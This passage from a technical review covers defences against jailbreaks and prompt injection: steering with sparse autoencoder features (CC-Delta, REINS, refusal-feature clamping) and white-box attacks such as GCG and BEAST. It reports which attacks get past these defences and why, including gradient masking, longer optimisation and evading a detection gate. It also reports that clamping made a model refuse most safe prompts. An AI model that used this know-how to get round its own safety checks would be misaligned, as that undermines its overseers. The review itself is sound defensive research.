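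In the other full-access test, the attacker tried to change a detail in a call that the user had requested, such as the recipient of a message. Only 1 of 52 attempts succeeded, but Russinovich does not count this as white-box robustness. The attack tried to produce the altered call at a point in the reply where none of 306 real compromises had occurred, because the model always reasoned first. It could have failed because the defence worked or because it targeted the wrong point. A corrected version also recorded 1 success in 52 attempts, which was a scoring error, but in 51 cases the optimisation stalled before reaching its goal. A full-access attack on Qwen3-30B found nothing in 16 cases, which Russinovich calls inconclusive.

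The caution was justified, because trying 24 wordings on each of 18 cases was enough to change the call in 13. There was only one success under a stricter count, which required the model to repeat the attacker's text exactly. The most effective wordings included bland corrections that claimed no authority, whereas Russinovich had computed the steering direction largely from instructions that did.

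The decision to change a call also seems to form late. Classifiers using the activations on the injected text predicted whether the model would obey only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.53). The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.90 once the model was writing the altered value. CounterSteer edits only the retrieved text, so it acts before this signal appears. Steering while the model wrote its reply hardly helped, and 11 of the 18 cases still failed. Against SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model's weights, the same search succeeded in only 1 of 18 cases, but SecAlign's training had included the same kinds of wording.

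## 2026: sparse autoencoder features as the steering signal

Steering a language model along one direction can stop many jailbreaks, but it often damages unrelated abilities. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help by separating the concepts.

### Crowded activations and sparse features

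Suppose a layer has two dimensions but represents three concepts (refusal, computer code and cooking) along directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so adding 2 units along the refusal direction lowers the layer's values along the code and cooking directions by 1 each. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and probably many more concepts, so the overlaps are smaller but far more numerous.

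Superposition may also make attacks easier. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they represented more features per dimension. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses an SAE's error in reconstructing the activations as a proxy.

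An SAE converts activations $h$ into feature values $z$ and back again:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

In one public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, $z$ has about 131,000 entries, 32 times as many as $h$. The function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features to make $\hat h$, an approximate copy of $h$.

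The average difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests mixes changes in refusal with changes in length, format and topic. With an SAE, a defender can in principle keep the relevant features and drop the rest. But the steering change still has to be applied in the model's original dimensions, where the refusal direction overlaps with those for code and cooking.

### Clamping one refusal feature

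In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a simple method to find a feature that increases refusals in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They found that fewer than 100 features were active while the model refused one harmful request. They then set candidate features to a high value on 250 test prompts and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

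Their method holds, or clamps, that feature at a constant $c$ for every token. If $w_j$ is the feature's column in the decoder, the activations become

$$h' = h + (c - z_j)\,w_j .$$

| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Safety system prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
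| Success of a multi-turn jailbreak | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused two-thirds of safe prompts and lost more than half its accuracy in mathematics. On MMLU, the steered model picked answer C far too often. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the benchmark questions, so refusals didn't cause the loss of accuracy. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could do even more damage, so the problem seems to be forcing any feature to a high value. A system prompt telling the model to consider safety worked better against the multi-turn jailbreak and left accuracy almost unchanged, but it tripled the share of safe Wild Guard prompts the model refused.

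### How CC-Delta chooses its features

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) proposed a more selective method called CC-Delta. It learns from jailbreaks that wrap extra text around a harmful request but leave the request unchanged. CC-Delta compares only the request's tokens, which appear both with and without the wrapper.

For pair $i$, let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the feature values at token $t$ of the plain request, and $\tilde z_t^{(i)}$ the values at the matching token inside the jailbreak. The difference, averaged over the request's $T$ tokens, is

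$$d^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^{(i)} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde z_t^{(i)} .$$

CC-Delta discards features that change in more than 95% of pairs, because such changes probably reflect shared formatting. It tests the rest with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks a feature's non-zero differences by absolute size and compares the rank totals for increases and decreases. For example, differences of +3, +2, +4, −1 and +5 give a total of 14 for the increases and 1 for the decrease. If the wrapper had no consistent effect, the two totals would usually be similar.

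Testing 131,000 features at the usual 5% level could let through more than 6,500 by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass. It sorts the $F$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{F} .$$

CC-Delta ranks the surviving features by their standardised median shift,

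$$R_f = \frac{|\mathrm{median}(d_f)|}{\mathrm{std}(d_f)+\epsilon} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that stays the same in more than half of the pairs has a median of zero and ranks last. The defender keeps the top $n$ features, usually tens to hundreds.

### The encoder cancels out

The steering step encodes the activations, adds the average difference $\Delta$ to the chosen features and decodes the result. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so CC-Delta also adds back the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$. With a mask $m$ that is 1 for chosen features and 0 for others, and a strength $\alpha$, the new activations are

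$$\tilde h = W_{\text{dec}}\big(z + \alpha\, m\odot\Delta\big) + b_{\text{dec}} + e .$$

Substituting $e = h - (W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}})$ removes both $z$ and the constant:

$$\tilde h = h + v, \qquad v = \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}(m\odot\Delta) .$$

The vector $v$ doesn't depend on the prompt. Assogba and colleagues derived this result and checked it on about 15,800 token positions per model, where the two calculations agreed to within rounding error. Adding $v$ directly takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 milliseconds for running the SAE.

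At inference, CC-Delta therefore has the same form as dense steering, which adds a fixed vector computed without an SAE. The interpretability signal only helps choose the vector. CC-Delta adds the same vector for harmless prompts as for jailbreaks, a problem AlphaSteer was designed to avoid. But a white-box test would be easy to run, because adding a constant at one layer creates no detector for an attacker to evade and no new obstacle to gradients.

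*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) also decodes a set of chosen features into a single vector. It selects features by how far they are expected to move the model's overall pattern of active features towards a target, on the grounds that the easiest features to interpret aren't necessarily the most useful for steering.

### Safety and utility

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models using public SAEs. They split 808 harmful requests equally between training and testing and applied twelve jailbreak methods, six that wrap the request and six that rewrite it. They trained CC-Delta on five of the wrapping methods and kept the sixth and all the rewriting methods out of training. They also tested an automated attack, PAIR, for a total of thirteen attacks.

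The safety score is 100% minus the average harmfulness score that two automated judges gave the replies. Utility is the average of MMLU, IFEval (a test of following instructions) and fluency. Each table cell gives safety, then utility. For the two steering methods, the scores are from the safest setting at which none of the three utility measures fell by more than 10 points.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Dense steering | Safety reminder in prompt | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training |
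|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9, 74.2 | 63.3, 70.7 | 60.4, 70.5 | 60.1, 74.8 | 83.2, 34.6 | 91.3, 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2, 84.4 | 70.5, 80.5 | 70.1, 80.7 | 63.8, 84.2 | 87.4, 36.8 | 99.3, 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5, 84.2 | 74.1, 80.3 | 67.4, 84.2 | 77.3, 84.2 | 74.3, 84.4 | 99.8, 35.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3, 84.7 | 70.4, 79.5 | 57.3, 80.8 | 64.1, 85.1 | 86.2, 50.7 | 79.5, 83.1 |

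CC-Delta clearly beat dense steering on Llama and Qwen, but the two performed nearly equally on Gemma-2-9B. On jailbreak types held out of training, CC-Delta did better on all four models. CC-Delta had two settings to tune, the number of features and the strength, while dense steering had only one, so CC-Delta had more chances to find a good combination within the limit.

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both fine-tune the model. Circuit breakers change its internal representation of harmful content so that harmful replies break down. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to behave safely despite the perturbations. On Qwen, latent adversarial training beat CC-Delta on both measures. It made the other three models much safer but less useful than CC-Delta did, mainly because they became worse at following instructions.

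The utility score understates how useful a model with circuit breakers remains, because Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are meant to disrupt. Gemma-2-9B with circuit breakers scored 3.3% for fluency but 72.0% on MMLU, almost the same as the original model's 72.3%. However, its IFEval score fell from 81.1% to 35.0%, so part of the loss in utility was real.

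Simpler defences also compare well. A written reminder to behave responsibly was safer than CC-Delta on Llama and didn't reduce utility. Screening prompts with OpenAI's moderation service gave safety scores of 79% to 84%, higher than CC-Delta's in the table on every model. Assogba and colleagues assumed that screening leaves utility unchanged, so their figures don't count harmless prompts that it might block. They point out that CC-Delta can reach higher safety scores than screening, up to about 99%, but at that setting fluency was below 20% on all four models.

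The SAE seems to help in choosing the vector. In tests on Llama, removing either the token matching or the statistical filter made the trade-off worse. Dense steering, which doesn't use an SAE, no longer improved safety when token matching was added.

### What "adaptive" means in these tests

Assogba and colleagues call PAIR an adaptive attack. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a prompt up to twenty times in response to the target model's replies, but it has no access to the target's weights, gradients or steering vector, and it is not tailored to CC-Delta. No attacker in the evaluation had white-box access.

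The table gives safety scores under PAIR for two limits on how far any utility measure could fall.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, 10 points | Dense steering, 10 points | CC-Delta, 25 points | Dense steering, 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0% | 29.6% | 24.4% | 67.5% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4% | 25.2% | 21.8% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 32.0% | 18.3% | 66.7% | 18.3% |
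| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.3% | 36.4% | 21.1% | 62.9% | 27.5% |

CC-Delta beat dense steering in every row, but its safety scores at the stricter limit were only 25% to 36%. The moderation service scored 36% to 39% when it screened prompts. An attacker who could optimise against $h+v$ directly might do better than PAIR.

### Features that mark the start of a prompt

Based on the results on new attacks, Assogba and colleagues suggest that their features reflect how jailbreaks work, not just surface formatting. The features were hard to interpret. The top one on Llama seemed to concern free speech law, the next had no clear pattern, and the third responded to stories about musicians. All of the top 25 were less active inside a jailbreak, and only six were active there at all.

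Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, offer an explanation. They measure how much a feature depends on each earlier token $x_t$ by its squared gradient, convert these values into shares $p_t$ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

The result is 0 if the feature depends on a single token and 3 if it depends equally on eight.

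Lin and colleagues repeated CC-Delta's selection on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Of the 25 chosen features, 21 scored zero and were active almost only at the first position of the plain request. When a wrapper comes before the request, the request's tokens are no longer at the start, so a feature that marks the start of a prompt is no longer active on them. The comparison picks up this change whether or not the request is harmful. CC-Delta's filter for near-universal changes evidently doesn't remove all such features.

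They then steered with different subsets against a type of jailbreak held out of the selection.

| Steering vector | Length | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 88.7% |
| 21 position features | 2.04 | 91.1% |
| 4 content features | 2.40 | 50.4% |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% |

The position features produced the whole improvement. They did much better than a random vector of the same length, but a random vector as long as the full vector still achieved about 70% of the improvement. These results cover one model and one held-out attack, and the table doesn't show how each vector affected ordinary tasks. Even so, they are good evidence that a vector built from SAE features can stop jailbreaks without representing anything about harm.

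### Changing different features for each prompt

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps using the SAE during inference. It lets the model begin its reply, uses gradients to find the features that most support that reply, and sets them to zero when the model generates its answer again. It also strengthens a fixed set of refusal features at the start of the answer. Which features are suppressed and how large the change is both depend on the prompt, so no single vector can replace the SAE.

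Ding and colleagues tested this on 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. Without a defence, Qwen3.5-4B-Base gave harmful replies to 90.3% of them. An adapted version of O'Brien and colleagues' method lowered this to 65.0%, but the model clearly refused only 2.3% of the requests, and 19.0% of its replies were degenerate text. REINS lowered harmful replies to 26.3% and raised clear refusals to 63.7%, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 50.0% to 45.4%.

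Adding a gate that applies REINS only to suspicious prompts brought accuracy back to 49.9%, and 26.7% of replies were harmful. The gate compares a prompt's average features with a stored pattern and applies REINS if the result is above a threshold, so an attacker could try to stay below it, as CLIP-MAD did against the CLIP defences. Ding and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts and didn't test such an attack.

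### Passing every activation through an SAE

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026), Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal examined the effect of keeping an SAE in the model without steering any feature. They inserted a public SAE at one middle layer of each of six models and replaced the activations $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat h$. CC-Delta adds the reconstruction error back, but this method leaves it out, so the model loses whatever the SAE fails to represent.

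Saiyed and colleagues used two attacks that had full access to the model. GCG searches for text to add to a prompt using gradients, including those through the SAE, while BEAST searches using the model's output probabilities. For attacks optimised directly on the model under test, the SAE cut GCG's median success rate from 55.0% to 19.05% and BEAST's from 19.35% to 9.7%.

The BEAST result provides little evidence about robustness because, on four of the six undefended models, BEAST did worse than sending the harmful request with no attack. GCG was a stronger test, and its results varied widely.

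| Model | No SAE, direct GCG | SAE, no attack | SAE, GCG transferred from base model | SAE, direct GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

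On the Gemma models, attacking through the SAE worked better than transferring an attack. On both Llama models, attacking through the SAE did worse than the plain request, so the optimisation failed. An attacker could use whichever of the three options worked best. Taking the highest success rate for each defended model gives a median of 25.0%, and choosing separately for each prompt could only raise it.

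The effect also depends on the SAE's position and sparsity. On Gemma-2-9B, transferred attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% with one at layer 35. At layer 20, the rate rose from 0.9% with about 11 active features per token to 21.2% with about 310. With ready-made jailbreak prompts, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one classifier, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another.

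Saiyed and colleagues attribute the protection to the SAE acting as a bottleneck that leaves the attack fewer useful directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between GCG's gradients at successive steps rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and the attack's loss stayed higher. They argue that the protection isn't due to gradient masking, because gradients can pass through the SAE.

That argument is too quick. For the kind of SAE they describe, the derivative of the reconstruction is

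$$\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_{\text{enc}} ,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is active and 0 if it isn't. The gradient shows how to strengthen or weaken active features but contains nothing about how to switch on the others. IG-Defense's low temperature similarly hides how to change the choice of mask. GCG is less dependent on gradients than PGD, because it uses them to shortlist changes and then tests those changes on the model, but a poor shortlist can still make it fail.

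Longer attacks give further reason for doubt. Saiyed and colleagues compared attacks of 500 and 1,500 steps on 50 prompts. With more steps, attacks computed on the base model didn't improve against the SAE. But attacks computed on the SAE version of Llama-3.1-8B became much stronger, and their success rate on the undefended model rose from 24% to 64%. The main tests stopped at 500 steps, when attacks computed through the SAE were evidently still improving.
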